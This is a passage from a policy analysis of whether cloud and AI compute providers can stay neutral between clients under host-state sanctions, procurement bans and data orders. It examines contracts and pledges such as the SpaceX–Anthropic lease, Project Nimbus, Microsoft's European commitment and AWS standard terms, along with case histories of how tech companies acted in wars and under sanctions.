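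| Defence procurement ban (section 3252 of the military code) | The defence secretary or the head of a military department | That the ban is needed to reduce a supply-chain risk and milder measures are not reasonably available | The law restricts challenges when the department withholds its reasons |
| Wider procurement ban (Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, 2018) | The homeland security secretary, the defence secretary or the intelligence director, each for different agencies | A supply-chain risk, normally after giving the supplier a chance to reply | The federal appeals court in Washington can review the order |

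Congress has to renew some of these powers periodically, including most of the Defense Production Act and Section 702.

Sanctions are the most direct threat to continuity of service. Once the Treasury blocks a client, an American company generally has to stop serving it unless the Treasury issues a licence. Export controls work best against chips that are physically delivered. The Commerce Department has traditionally not treated renting remote access to a chip as exporting it. However, it can restrict an American company's support for certain weapons programmes and foreign military intelligence services.

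The Defense Production Act is more of a threat to abstention and impartial supply, because it lets the government put its own orders ahead of everyone else's. The act's definition of national defence includes military aid to foreign nations, so Washington could try to claim all 5,000 spare chips for the president of the republic, even if the company had promised half of them to the assembly. In *How to Regulate the Cloud*, Ramzanali (2025) wants Congress to designate cloud computing as critical infrastructure, and notes that this would let the government allocate cloud capacity for defence under the act. The designation might make the cloud safer from attack, but it would also give the host state more control over neutral providers.

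The act also protects a company from liability for damages when it breaks a contract in order to obey. An American court would therefore be unlikely to make the company pay a bond for breaking its promise of neutrality under such an order. A foreign bank might still pay the bond from money it already held, but sanctions could make that payment illegal if it went to the assembly.

An order to hand over data leaves the service running, so the client may never notice it. A judge has to see evidence before issuing an ordinary criminal warrant. Section 702 protects a foreign ministry much less, because the government can target foreigners abroad without showing a judge that each one has done anything wrong. Encryption may limit what a provider can hand over, but a provider that can read its client's requests can't claim to be unable to hand them over.

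A procurement ban makes neutrality expensive for a provider without ordering it to do anything. This expense is the cost *S* in the earlier model. The government can threaten a ban without making a formal decision that the provider could challenge in court, and the provider may give in to the threat. The government has also used such bans against AI suppliers, including Anthropic in 2026.

American courts sometimes stop a president. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills during the Korean War without authority from Congress. But Congress has since left presidents with broad economic powers, and judges tend to defer to the government on security. Even a successful lawsuit may be decided too late to help a client in the middle of a coup.

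The host state can also influence who counts as the client. In January 2019 the United States recognised Juan Guaidó as Venezuela's interim president, although Nicolás Maduro still controlled the ministries. Under a banking law, the secretary of state certified that Guaidó could control certain Venezuelan government accounts at American banks. No equivalent law covers passwords to a cloud account. But the Supreme Court has held that only the president can recognise a foreign government, and if two factions sued over the same account, an American judge would probably accept the president's choice. A provider that had promised continuity to "the government" would then owe it to the faction Washington recognised.

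### European blocking rules

The European Union's 1996 blocking statute forbids European companies to comply with listed American sanctions laws, mainly concerning Cuba and Iran. Companies that lose money because of those laws can sue for compensation, and the European Commission can allow a company to comply if defying them would seriously harm it.

The most relevant test began after the United States restored its sanctions on Iran in 2018, when the telephone company Telekom Deutschland cancelled its contracts with the German branch of Bank Melli Iran. The telephone company's parent group made about half its revenue in the United States. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a company normally need not explain why it is ending a contract, but if the evidence suggests that it is obeying one of the listed laws, it has to prove otherwise. If it can't, a national court can cancel the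 termination, unless this would cost the company too much.

That gives European clients a limited right to continuity. The court has to weigh the harm to the provider, so the more business a provider does in America, the stronger its case for withdrawing. SWIFT suspended Iranian banks in 2018 despite the statute. The statute also covers only the sanctions laws on its list, so it would not help a client that lost its service under a new American export control.

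The EU's Data Act requires cloud companies to take steps to prevent foreign governments from accessing non-personal data held in Europe when that access would conflict with European law. An American company could then face an American order to hand over the data and a European duty to refuse. The company may fight the order, but European law cannot guarantee that it will win in an American court. Such rules are more likely to work on a European provider that has little business in the United States, but few such providers have large numbers of AI chips.

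### Equal treatment by statute

Legislators could also require providers to be neutral. Two reports from the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, an American policy research group, include draft bills that would do so. The idea dates back to at least the fourteenth century, when English courts required innkeepers to serve customers equally.

Ramzanali's proposal would make it illegal for a cloud company to discriminate among similarly situated customers in access, price or quality. It would also bar the company from offering volume discounts, charging customers to move their data elsewhere, or putting its own businesses, partners or investments first when chips are scarce. Customers could sue for three times their losses and ask a judge for an emergency order. Federal and state officials could also sue.

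The draft by Ramzanali and Rajan covers model providers. Besides the general ban on unreasonable discrimination, it would require them to publish their policies on refusing service and on who gets priority. That would help a client tell a general shortage from hostile treatment. Ramzanali and Rajan also consider voluntary neutrality, but argue that companies have little reason to limit themselves without outside pressure and that self-regulation is often bad at finding violations.

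Both reports are about competition. The remedy suits start-ups like Windsurf, but it is much harder to say whether two factions are "similarly situated". The ministries in the republic have a large account, a payment history and an army, while the assembly has a small account and a claim to be the lawful government. The company could argue that these are different kinds of customer, and a judge would have to decide how much the politics mattered.

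Suppose the company prefers the president and refuses the assembly's order. The cloud bill might help the assembly, because it contains no general permission to refuse customers on political grounds. Its ban on volume discounts would also remove one of the president's commercial advantages. But the assembly would have to be allowed to sue. The bill borrows its definition of a "person" from an American antitrust law, under which the Supreme Court let India sue in 1978. The Court added that only governments the United States recognises and is at peace with may do so. If the United States recognised the president, the assembly might have to find a company or a citizen to sue in its place.

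The model bill would not require a provider to serve anyone on a federal sanctions or export-control list, or anyone the government has identified as a national security, intelligence or law enforcement risk. If Washington wanted the company to refuse the assembly, it could therefore lift the duty of neutrality by putting the assembly on such a list. The cloud bill has no similar list of exceptions, but it states that it does not limit the application of any other law, so sanctions would still override it.

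Both bills make exceptions for foreign adversaries. Ramzanali explains that the cloud bill's definition would cover a Commerce Department list that includes China, Russia and the "Maduro Regime", the last of which is one side of a dispute within a country. An entity under an adversary's control could not sue under the cloud bill, and a model provider could refuse to serve it. The bills would therefore restrict a provider from taking sides on its own initiative but let it take a side that its government had already chosen.

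Ramzanali's bill might help more in a dispute over an AI company, because it would also make cloud companies give up their AI model businesses within a year, including any interest that gives them sensitive information about a model developer or influence over its strategy. A cloud company without such ties would be easier to trust, though the bill might still allow purely passive shareholdings.

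## What compute contracts and public pledges say

Until a legislature passes a bill like those, a client can rely only on what its provider has signed or announced. How well that protects the client depends on what the provider has to do, which exceptions it kept, who decides when an exception applies, how much warning the client gets, and what the client can claim afterwards. Most compute contracts are secret. The best documented is between SpaceX and Anthropic, because both companies sold shares to the public in 2026 and had to describe the deal to investors.

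### Ninety days' notice

In May 2026 Anthropic rented all of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis with more than 220,000 Nvidia chips, from SpaceX. SpaceX had become a competitor three months earlier, when it acquired Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, which makes Claude's rival Grok.

Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) reports that SpaceX told investors on 20 May that Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, nearly $45 billion in total, and that either company could leave with 90 days' notice. About a week later, Musk wrote that the deal was really a 180-day lease. The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease* quotes him saying that SpaceX had asked for the short term, would give Anthropic "a reasonable off-ramp", and might need the chips back if compute became very scarce.

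SpaceX then added the missing detail to its prospectus, as Campbell pointed out in *Elon Musk's Very Loud IPO Quiet Period*. Under the terms described in SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the 90-day exit is available only after the first three months. That adds up to about 180 days, so the corrected prospectus matches what Musk said.

Anthropic published its own prospectus in October, after the companies had amended the deal. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares the two companies' filings.

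| Date of filing | Monthly payment | Maximum total | First notice | Earliest exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 May 2026 | $1.25bn | Nearly $45bn | Any time | 90 days later |
| 3 June 2026 | $1.25bn | Nearly $45bn | About August 2026 | About November 2026 |
| 26 October 2026 | About $3.1bn once SpaceX has delivered everything | $120.5bn | January 2027 for one agreement, March 2027 for the other | About April 2027 for one, May or June for the other |

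The headline figure of $120.5 billion is a poor guide to how long Anthropic can count on the chips. If both agreements ran until the end of June 2027 and Anthropic paid the full rate from November 2026, it would pay about $25 billion over those eight months, roughly a fifth of the maximum. Any payments and access to the chips after that depend on neither company wanting to leave.

Ninety days' notice also gives a client little time to replace a data centre. SpaceX says in its prospectus that a new 100-megawatt site normally takes about two years, and that it got the first part of Colossus II running in 91 days. Even a client that built as fast as SpaceX could not finish within the notice period. In practice, it would try to rent chips elsewhere, which is hard in a shortage.

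Anthropic has firmer contracts with other suppliers. Infobae's *Anthropic pagará hasta USD 120.500 millones a SpaceX por cómputo* (2026) cites a trade publication's finding that Anthropic's agreements with Google, Amazon and Microsoft are mostly non-cancellable, except for serious uncorrected breaches. Anthropic has to pay for that capacity even if it doesn't use it. So suppliers will commit to supplying compute for years, but the client gives up its freedom to leave.

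### Who decides what harms humanity

Musk also made a public promise when the lease was announced. *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal* (Willison, 2026) reproduces his posts. Musk compared the lease to SpaceX's rocket business, which launches competitors' satellites "with fair terms and pricing". He said SpaceX would provide compute to AI companies that were taking the right steps to make AI good for humanity, but SpaceX reserved the right to take the compute back if a client's AI "engages in actions that harm humanity".

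This is a promise of impartial supply to clients Musk approves of. He wrote that he had spent a lot of time with senior Anthropic staff the week before and had come away impressed. On 12 February he had called the company's AI "misanthropic and evil", according to IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'*. His opinion reversed in 83 days, less than the notice period. Willison assumed that Musk would decide what harms humanity, and called the arrangement a new supply-chain risk for Anthropic.

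The contract isn't public, so nobody outside the two companies knows whether it includes the right to reclaim. Roytburg (2026) noted in *Elon Musk called Anthropic 'evil' 3 months ago* that the right was missing from the press release. Staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American share offerings, asked SpaceX whether it had considered filing the agreements, and its lawyers replied that it didn't have to file them.

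Anthropic's prospectus calls the initial periods "non-cancelable", which is some evidence against SpaceX having a broad right to take the chips back whenever Musk thinks Claude has become dangerous. But non-cancelable contracts usually still let one side end them after a serious breach by the other. If the agreements include rules on acceptable use, SpaceX might be able to treat harmful conduct by Claude as a breach.

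A right to reclaim compute will matter less after March 2027, because SpaceX will then be able to end both agreements on 90 days' notice without giving a reason. The right would then determine only whether Anthropic has those 90 days to move or none, though that could still decide the outcome of a crisis that lasts a week.

Musk is also unusually free to act on his judgement. According to its prospectus, SpaceX expected him to hold about 82.4% of the votes after its share offering and to control who sits on the board. He can replace most of the directors, so he has less need than Texaco's Rieber did to act without the board's knowledge. The investor Gene Munster told Roytburg that the deal had an 80% chance of lasting two years, and that the risk came more from the person in charge of the clause than from the clause itself.

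### What each company would lose

A supplier may keep a weak promise if breaking it would hurt its business too much. SpaceX appears to depend heavily on Anthropic for revenue. In the third quarter of 2026, a client that SpaceX identified only as Customer B accounted for 34.5% of SpaceX's revenue, which was about $14.6 billion. That share was up from 19.5% in the second quarter. Bloomberg reported that Customer B was Anthropic, citing one person familiar with the matter, and Cape Fear Advisors found that the amounts were consistent with this.

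SpaceX's dependence on Anthropic for revenue should grow. Customer B paid about $5 billion that quarter, while Anthropic expects to owe SpaceX about $9.3 billion a quarter from December. If SpaceX's other revenue stayed the same, about half of its total would come from Anthropic.

Anthropic depends on SpaceX too. All its compute cost $5.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026, according to Infobae, so the SpaceX bill alone will soon be larger than that. The Next Web reported that Anthropic used the new chips to raise the limits on how many requests customers can send to Claude. If it lost the chips, it might have to lower those limits again.

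This looks like the exchange of hostages that Williamson described, except that his hostages were specialised investments, while SpaceX told the SEC that its chips' capacity "would easily be redeployed to other customers", or to Grok, if Anthropic left, because AI compute was so scarce. SpaceX also said either side could leave "without adverse contractual consequences".

SpaceX had a reason to play down its dependence, since companies have to file contracts on which their business substantially depends. But the argument is plausible, and it means that the value of the hostage depends on the market for chips. Suppose SpaceX ended both agreements with two years left at $3.1 billion a month:

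- In a weak market, it might take three months to find new tenants, who then paid 20% less. SpaceX would lose about $22 billion.
- In a shortage, it might find tenants within a month who paid 10% more. SpaceX would gain about $4 billion.

A shortage is also when Anthropic would have the most trouble finding other chips, so the promise is weakest when Anthropic most needs it. Musk more or less said so when he explained why he wanted a short lease. In a glut, SpaceX would have far more to lose than Anthropic if the lease ended.

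SpaceX's own plans could have the same effect as a shortage. The company told investors that the deal let it move capacity to its own projects if it needed to. A provider that also trains a competing model always has another use for its chips, and that use becomes more valuable if the model improves.

Signals about the future of Anthropic's contract with SpaceX conflict so far. According to an unconfirmed note that circulated on X in November, Anthropic did not expect the contract to continue beyond mid-2027. Musk replied that he was willing to take the capacity back but expected the opposite. A week later he said Anthropic would probably want another 10 gigawatts, almost six times the 1.7 gigawatts SpaceX had at the end of September. IBTimes UK's *SpaceX in Mad Dash to Finish New Data Centres* points out that neither company has announced such an order.

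SpaceX has accepted a large penalty clause to get a deal it wanted. In April 2026, before it bought the coding company Cursor, SpaceX agreed to supply Cursor with compute in exchange for an option to buy the company. Under the terms in SpaceX's prospectus, SpaceX would owe Cursor $10 billion if SpaceX gave up the option or if Cursor ended the agreement because SpaceX had seriously breached it.

That fee worked as a bond. In the earlier model, $10 billion beyond the winner's reach would keep a provider neutral if its help would raise the president's chance of winning from 40% to at most 55%. It would deter many smaller betrayals but not decisive ones. Bonds of this size are clearly possible in the AI business, but Anthropic's much larger deal has no publicly known equivalent.

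### Project Nimbus

A government with enough bargaining power can write the exceptions itself. Project Nimbus is a contract worth about $1.2 billion under which Google and Amazon have provided cloud services to the Israeli government, including its armed forces, since 2021. Israeli officials said at the time that the companies could not shut down services because of boycott pressure or refuse to serve particular government bodies.

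In October 2025 the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call published more of the terms, based on leaked Israeli documents. They reported that the companies may not suspend or restrict Israel's access, even if it breaks their terms of service, and that they face financial penalties and lawsuits if they do. Israel can reportedly use any of the services as it likes as long as it obeys Israeli law, respects copyright and doesn't resell the technology. The contract is not public, and Google has said that Nimbus customers must follow its policies, which is hard to reconcile with this account.

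These terms strongly guarantee continuity, but only to one party. A supplier bound by them can't abstain from that party's wars, and the client has no reason to care whether the supplier serves its enemies on equal terms. In a dispute inside a state, the ban on singling out government bodies could protect more than one side. In the invented republic, a clause meant to protect the army from foreign activists would also forbid the company to cut off the assembly or the courts. But if the president's finance ministry manages the contract, it could close the assembly's and the courts' accounts itself.

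The reporters also described a secret signal for cases in which a foreign court ordered one of the companies to hand over Israeli data and forbade it to tell Israel. Within 24 hours, the company would have to pay Israel a sum based on the foreign country's telephone code. The sum would be 1,000 shekels for the United States (+1) and 3,900 for Italy (+39). If even this was too revealing, the company would pay 100,000 shekels.

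Both companies denied evading their legal obligations, and Israel's finance ministry denied making companies break the law. If the account is accurate, Israel expected an American company to obey an American order and settled for finding out about it. A former American security official told the reporters that the scheme was clever but risky, since a judge might well see the payment as a breach of the secrecy order.

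Clients can obtain such terms by making suppliers compete. Microsoft also bid for Nimbus, and people familiar with the negotiations told the same reporters that refusing some Israeli demands had hurt its bid. As a result, Microsoft kept more freedom to withdraw, and in September 2025 it withdrew services from an Israeli military unit.

### A promise to go to court

Microsoft's European pledge directly addresses orders from the host state. In April 2025, when many European officials were worried about depending on American technology, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, announced several digital commitments. He said that if any government ordered Microsoft to "suspend or cease cloud operations in Europe", the company would contest the order promptly and vigorously, including in court. Microsoft would write this commitment into its contracts with European national governments and the European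 Commission, making it binding on the company and all its subsidiaries.

Microsoft has promised to fight an order to cut off clients, but not to keep the service running while it does so. Sanctions usually take effect at once, so unless a judge quickly suspended the order, clients could lose service even if Microsoft kept its promise.

The wording leaves another gap, because an order to stop "cloud operations in Europe" sounds like one covering a whole country or continent, while American sanctions more often name a particular person or organisation. Microsoft could argue that losing one sanctioned client does not count as ceasing operations, so it has no duty to sue. A private company without the clause in its contract couldn't demand a lawsuit in either case.

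Smith also said that Microsoft would arrange for European partners to keep services going if it lost, and would give them a legal right to use backup copies of its code stored in Switzerland. This resembles the fuel bank in Kazakhstan, because it gives someone else control of a reserve before a crisis. Europe already has the data centres, so the partners would mainly need software, passwords and skilled staff.

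A backup of the code would still be hard to use. Running a large cloud service from someone else's code takes a lot of practice, and without updates the code would soon become insecure. American export controls can also apply to American software stored abroad, so the US government might order the partners not to use it. The partners could ignore such an order only if they could afford to lose their American business.

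The commitment protects data less well than it protects service. In June 2025 a French senator asked Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's head of legal affairs, whether he could guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to the American government without French approval. Carniaux, who was under oath, said he could not, but added that no such transfer had happened.

### The standard terms

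Most clients can't negotiate like Israel or the European Commission. They accept a standard form, such as the Customer Agreement of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, which gives the company several ways out:

- Amazon can suspend an account immediately upon notice if it decides that the client's use poses a security risk, could be unlawful, or could expose Amazon or anyone else to liability.
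- It can end the agreement for any reason with at least 30 days' notice.
- It can end the agreement immediately to comply with the law or with "requests of governmental entities".

The last of these is the most dangerous for a client in a political dispute. An official can make a request by telephone, without issuing an order or making any finding that a court could review. Amazon would be within its rights to close the assembly's account after a single call. It could also use the first clause, which requires only that the assembly's use "could be" unlawful, since the president's lawyers would certainly say that it was.

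At least one AI company has given users less than thirty days' notice. Willison mentions that, the night before Anthropic announced its lease, xAI told users of several hosted Grok models that it would shut those models down in about two weeks. Some users had recently spent money on moving to one of them. xAI wanted to retire the models, and no dispute was involved.

The AWS agreement also limits what a client can recover. It excludes damages for lost profits and for the service being unavailable, apart from credits under separate service guarantees. It caps any other damages at what the client paid for the affected services in the previous 12 months. If the assembly pays $3 an hour for each of its 500 chips, its yearly bill, and so the most it could recover, is about $13 million. That is about 0.13% of the $10 billion that the provider in the earlier model expected to gain from help that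 raised the president's chance from 40% to 60%.

The law that governs the contract can change this. German law, for instance, does not let a party exclude in advance its liability for deliberate breaches. A court may also order a provider to continue service, a possibility the German courts had to consider in Bank Melli's case against its telephone company. But if the contract allows the provider to leave with 30 days' notice, the client has no breach to sue over.

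These clauses mostly exist for good reasons. Amazon has to be able to stop a customer that is attacking other customers' machines, and no company could price a promise to cover every loss a client's business might suffer. But the standard contract does not distinguish an account that sends spam from one that belongs to one side of a divided government.

### Nvidia and Hugging Face

A supplier can also be sold. Hugging Face runs the website where many developers publish and download open-weight models. When Nvidia confirmed in September 2026 that it was buying the company, it promised to leave the site open.

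The word "open" could mean that anyone can still download models, that the site will stay free, or that it will treat software for competing companies' chips equally. Nvidia has the strongest motive to break the last promise. It could keep every page accessible and still put models that run best on its own chips at the top of search results. Developers who use the site would find it very hard to prove this was unfair, and a public statement gives them little basis for a lawsuit.

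Nvidia made a similar promise in 2020, when it tried to buy Arm, whose chip designs many of Nvidia's competitors use. It said Arm would keep its open licensing and remain neutral among its customers. The FTC still sued to block the purchase in December 2021, arguing that Nvidia would have the means and motive to undermine its competitors. Nvidia abandoned the deal two months later.

A regulator can make such a promise enforceable by approving a purchase only on that condition. China did this in 2020, when it let Nvidia buy Mellanox, a maker of networking equipment, on the condition that Nvidia keep supplying Chinese customers on fair terms. The United States later barred Nvidia from selling its best chips to China. Nvidia obeyed, even though the condition exposed it to penalties in China. In September 2025 the Chinese regulator announced a preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken China's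 competition law and the conditions of the purchase.

### Orders, takeovers and profitable breaches

| Promise | What the provider must do | Who decides on exceptions | Notice | Client's remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX–Anthropic agreements | Supply the chips into 2029, unless either side leaves | Either company, once the fixed periods end; other exceptions are secret | 90 days | None if SpaceX gives proper notice; otherwise unknown |
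| Musk's posts | Supply companies that are good for humanity on fair terms | Apparently Musk | None stated | None stated |
| Project Nimbus, as reported | Serve every Israeli government body | Israel, in most cases | The companies may not suspend service | Penalties and lawsuits |
| Microsoft's European commitment | Contest orders to stop European cloud operations; prepare backups | Courts decide whether an order stands | None stated | A contract claim if Microsoft doesn't contest the order |
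| AWS standard agreement | Provide the service while the account is open | Amazon | None for suspension beyond the notice itself; 30 days to leave without a reason | At most 12 months' fees, with many losses excluded |
| Nvidia's pledge | Leave Hugging Face open | Nvidia | None stated | None, unless a regulator adds one |

An order from the host state would defeat nearly all of these commitments. Amazon's standard contract allows for such an order, and SpaceX, which launches American military satellites, is unlikely to defy Washington for a tenant. Israel could sue Google and Amazon for obeying an American order, but that would not restore the service. Only Microsoft's promise includes a plan for losing to the host state, so part of it might survive. Hugging Face's clients could keep using models they had already downloaded, whatever happened to Nvidia's pledge.

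A change of owner does less damage to signed contracts. Microsoft's commitments and the Nimbus commitments bind the companies, so they should survive a sale. A new owner of SpaceX would inherit the agreements with Anthropic but could give notice as soon as the fixed periods ended. AWS can transfer its standard agreement to a buyer without asking the client. A successor would probably disregard Musk's posts. Hugging Face's users had relied on its independence, and after the sale they had to rely on a pledge from the buyer, Nvidia.

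The hardest test of a commitment is whether it holds when the provider would gain more than it would lose by breaking it. The standard form contract fails this test by a huge margin, and the public pledges rely entirely on reputation. SpaceX's incentives to keep its commitment depend on the price of chips. Microsoft would have a lot to lose in Europe if it quietly accepted an order, but outsiders would struggle to tell a half-hearted lawsuit from a vigorous one.

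Nimbus does best here, partly because of its penalties, but also because Israel can exclude the companies from future contracts and the project's data centres are on Israeli territory. The president of the republic might obtain similar terms. The assembly, with 500 chips and a disputed claim to govern, would probably have to accept the standard contract.

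## How technology companies behaved in wars and under sanctions

Microsoft proposed that the whole technology industry should be neutral eight years before it promised to fight orders to close its European cloud. Since the proposal, it has faced a land war, American and European sanctions, and a scandal over an army's surveillance, so its conduct can be compared with what it said.

### The "Digital Switzerland" promise

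In February 2017 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, called for a treaty to protect civilians from cyberattacks by governments. Microsoft's *The need for a Digital Geneva Convention* (2017) proposes that governments agree not to attack private companies or critical infrastructure, and that they report software flaws to the companies that could fix them instead of stockpiling them. An independent organisation, loosely modelled on the IAEA, would investigate attacks and publish evidence of which state was responsible.

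As a "Digital Switzerland", the industry would protect customers everywhere and never help to attack them. Smith summed this up as "100 percent defense and zero percent offense". Companies would also give security updates to all users, regardless of who was attacking them or why.

This promise of impartial supply covers only security. A company could keep it and still refuse to sell a country new software, or sell one army far more computing than it sells that army's enemy. Governments never adopted the treaty, which in any case would have covered attacks in peacetime.

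Smith later asked for protection in return. CyberScoop's *Microsoft’s Smith adds ‘cyber Red Cross’ to his ‘digital Geneva Convention’ call* reports that in November 2017 he suggested combatants should treat technology companies and their emergency teams as a kind of Red Cross and leave them alone. The comparison is imperfect because the Red Cross, unlike many technology companies, doesn't sell anything to the armies.

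In April 2018 Microsoft, Facebook and 32 other companies signed the Cybersecurity Tech Accord. They promised to try to protect all their customers from cyberattacks, and not to help governments attack "innocent citizens and enterprises". The word "innocent" makes this weaker than Smith's version, because a company can still help attack anyone it considers guilty. The signatories also promised to report publicly on their progress, but the accord has no penalties and nobody to judge complaints. Digital Trends' *Tech companies pledge to not help governments pull off cyberattacks* notes that Apple, Google and Amazon were not among the first signatories, so two of the three biggest cloud companies had not made these promises.

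### Microsoft takes Ukraine's side

Hours before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, Microsoft detected a new cyberattack on Ukrainian networks. It warned the government and, within three hours, updated its antivirus software to recognise the malware. Microsoft's *Digital technology and the war in Ukraine* (2022), published four days into the war, calls the invasion "unlawful and unjustified". It also says the company was giving Ukraine intelligence about attacks on targets including military institutions and arms makers, and was sharing information with NATO.

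A company can help an army protect its computers and still keep a promise to do only defensive work. The same promise would have required Microsoft to protect Russian customers too, and nothing in its public statements suggests that it withheld security updates from them. But Microsoft also condemned Russia's invasion and briefed Ukraine's allies, so Russia would not consider it neutral.

On 4 March 2022, Microsoft announced that it would suspend all new sales in Russia. It said in the same statement that it was "in addition" stopping many parts of its Russian business to comply with sanctions. This wording suggests that Microsoft chose to suspend sales, though it was coordinating closely with the American, British and European governments at the time. In 2024, by contrast, Microsoft closed many Russian organisations' cloud accounts because a new European rule banned supplying them with business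 management software.

Microsoft gave Ukraine free technology support. The Ukrainian government had kept its data on servers in its own buildings, and the law made it hard to move the data abroad until parliament changed the rules a week before the invasion. According to TechCentral.ie's *Microsoft says it has provided more than $100m in tech support*, Microsoft helped move 16 of the 17 ministries to the cloud. This probably saved a lot of data, since one of Russia's early missile strikes hit a government data centre. In *Extending our vital technology support for Ukraine* (2022), Microsoft valued another year of free support at about $100 million. By June 2026 it had given more than $700 million in aid and extended the programme to the end of 2027 (Microsoft, 2026). The aid was not purely civilian, since Ukraine's defence minister said the company's cloud supported "essential government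 and security operations".

Microsoft's support for Ukraine is a weak test of whether the company would resist pressure, because every government that mattered to its business wanted it to help, and Russia was a small market. Siding with the country under attack is hard to fault, but a client that expects to oppose Washington in a dispute should still find the episode worrying.

### The prosecutor's email

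On 6 February 2025 President Trump authorised sanctions on officials of the International Criminal Court (ICC), which had issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister. Karim Khan, the court's chief prosecutor, was the first target. *How sanctions can weaponize US tech against the ICC*, a Justice Info article, explains that an American who provides services to a sanctioned official risks up to twenty years in prison.

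In May the Associated Press, citing court staff, reported that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email address and that he had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service (passage reproduced on the Nexa mailing list, 2025). Smith denied that Microsoft had stopped serving the court (heise online, *Microsoft denies mail blockade at the International Criminal Court*). Microsoft in Denmark said it had been in touch with the court "throughout the process that resulted in the disconnection of its sanctioned official". Both statements can be true, because Microsoft could keep serving the court while one man lost his account, but neither identifies who disconnected him.

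British MPs pressed Microsoft on this in February 2026 (House of Commons Business and Trade Committee, *UK trade deal with the US, India and EU*, 2026). Hugh Milward, a Microsoft vice-president, said the court had decided to respond to the sanction by cutting Khan off. When an MP objected that Khan had lost his account because Microsoft had to obey the sanction, Milward answered "We did", then added that the court could switch its own users on and off. Briefly's *Microsoft asks UK Parliament to correct US sanction evidence* reports that the company later apologised to the committee for an inaccuracy and asked it to correct the record. Microsoft again said that it had been in contact with the court throughout and had never suspended its services, and maintained that the court controlled its users' access.

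Who removed Khan matters less than why. The court had very little choice if Microsoft warned that the court might lose all its Microsoft services unless it removed him, but Microsoft's version of events is fair if the court removed him as a precaution. Neither has published the correspondence that would show which happened. The American sanction was the cause in either case, but Microsoft chose how broadly to read the order and whether to challenge it, and it is not publicly known to have challenged it.

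Critics objected mainly to the contrast with Microsoft's recent promises to Europe. NL Times quotes Bert Hubert, a Dutch software expert, who said the company had promised this would never happen and added, "And now it happens anyway." Dutch members of parliament demanded an explanation from their government, according to Techzine's *Dutch parliament highly critical of Microsoft’s ICC blockade*. Hubert was a little unfair, because the European commitment was narrowly worded, but a client without legal advice would probably have read it as he did.

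The sanction also led court staff to copy evidence in case Microsoft had to stop serving the court, and it slowed the prosecutor's office for several months while the office worked out what was still legal. In October 2025 the court confirmed that it was replacing Microsoft's office software with OpenDesk, an open-source package from a German state company. Brussels Signal (2025) quotes a senior court official saying that the court had to reduce its dependence even if this was "expensive, inefficient and inconvenient in the short term".

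The court has nevertheless kept working, partly because by the end of 2025 the United States had sanctioned only eleven of its people, not the court itself. Justice Info's article lists what sanctions on the whole court might put at risk, including the American software prosecutors use to store and search evidence. It also warns of overcompliance, where a company withdraws more than the law requires because the rules are vague and the penalties severe.

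### Eight days without Outlook

Something like overcompliance may have happened to Nayara Energy, which runs one of India's largest oil refineries and is about 49% owned by the Russian oil company Rosneft. The European Union sanctioned Nayara on 18 July 2025. Four days later, Nayara's staff lost access to Outlook, Teams and data they had stored with Microsoft.

Nayara sued in the Delhi High Court. It said it had paid for its licences in full, that only the EU had imposed the sanctions, and that no American or Indian law required an American company to cut off an Indian one. It accused Microsoft of acting on its own reading of European law. Microsoft restored the service on 30 July, before the court had ruled, and said it was in talks with the EU about keeping it running. Microsoft did not publish its legal reasoning.

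European sanctions apply to companies incorporated in the EU and to business done wholly or partly there. They do not generally apply to an American parent company serving a customer in India. But Microsoft has large subsidiaries, data centres and staff in Europe, and if any of them helped to serve Nayara, they might have broken the law. Microsoft's lawyers may have needed a week to separate the Indian service from Europe or to get some reassurance from EU officials.

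The sanctions were still in force when Microsoft reconnected Nayara, so either they had never required the cut-off, or Microsoft found a lawful way to continue service that it could have looked for first. In either case, Microsoft itself chose to disconnect Nayara before asking whether it had to.

A provider with offices around the world can therefore face pressure from more than one government. The United States is Microsoft's host state, but the EU can also fine its subsidiaries and prosecute their managers. Nayara could put some pressure on Microsoft in return, because India is a huge market, its government had rejected the European sanctions, and an Indian judge could have ordered Microsoft's local subsidiary to act. Khan could not count on anything similar, since the government that sanctioned him was also Microsoft's own.

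The refinery kept running, and Nayara moved its email to Rediff, an Indian company. The suspension mainly made communication harder. Sanctions were already deterring shippers and buyers, so the harm the suspension did can't be reliably measured. A client that had run its refinery controls or payments through the same account would have been harmed much more.

### Unit 8200

Microsoft's third dispute of 2025 was about the Israeli military's use of its cloud and did not involve sanctions. On 6 August the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence agency, was using Microsoft's cloud to store recordings of huge numbers of phone calls by Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank. Much of the material was in the Netherlands. Sources told the reporters that officers had used the recordings to help choose targets for air strikes.

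Microsoft had already reviewed its work for Israel and announced in May that it had found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza. It admitted in the review that it couldn't see how customers used its software on their own servers (Fortune, 2025). Joe Lopez, an engineer who had protested at a company conference, told colleagues in an email that their leaders were lying about how the Israeli army used Microsoft's cloud.

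After the August report, Microsoft hired an outside law firm and began a new review. On 25 September, Microsoft (2025) announced that it had found evidence supporting parts of the report, including records of how much storage Israel's defence ministry was using in the Netherlands and of the ministry's use of AI services. The company disabled some of the ministry's subscriptions, citing terms of service that forbid mass surveillance of civilians. It continued its cybersecurity work for Israel.

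Microsoft said it had relied on its own business records and had not read the ministry's data. Heim and colleagues expected a cloud company to be able to do roughly this. Microsoft couldn't tell from the storage bill whose calls were in the files, but the bill and the journalists' sources together gave it enough evidence to act.

No government is known to have ordered the withdrawal, so the decision was the company's, and the company was not bound by terms like those reported for Project Nimbus. Staff protests, investors' questions and the risk of trouble with European data regulators all put pressure on it to withdraw.

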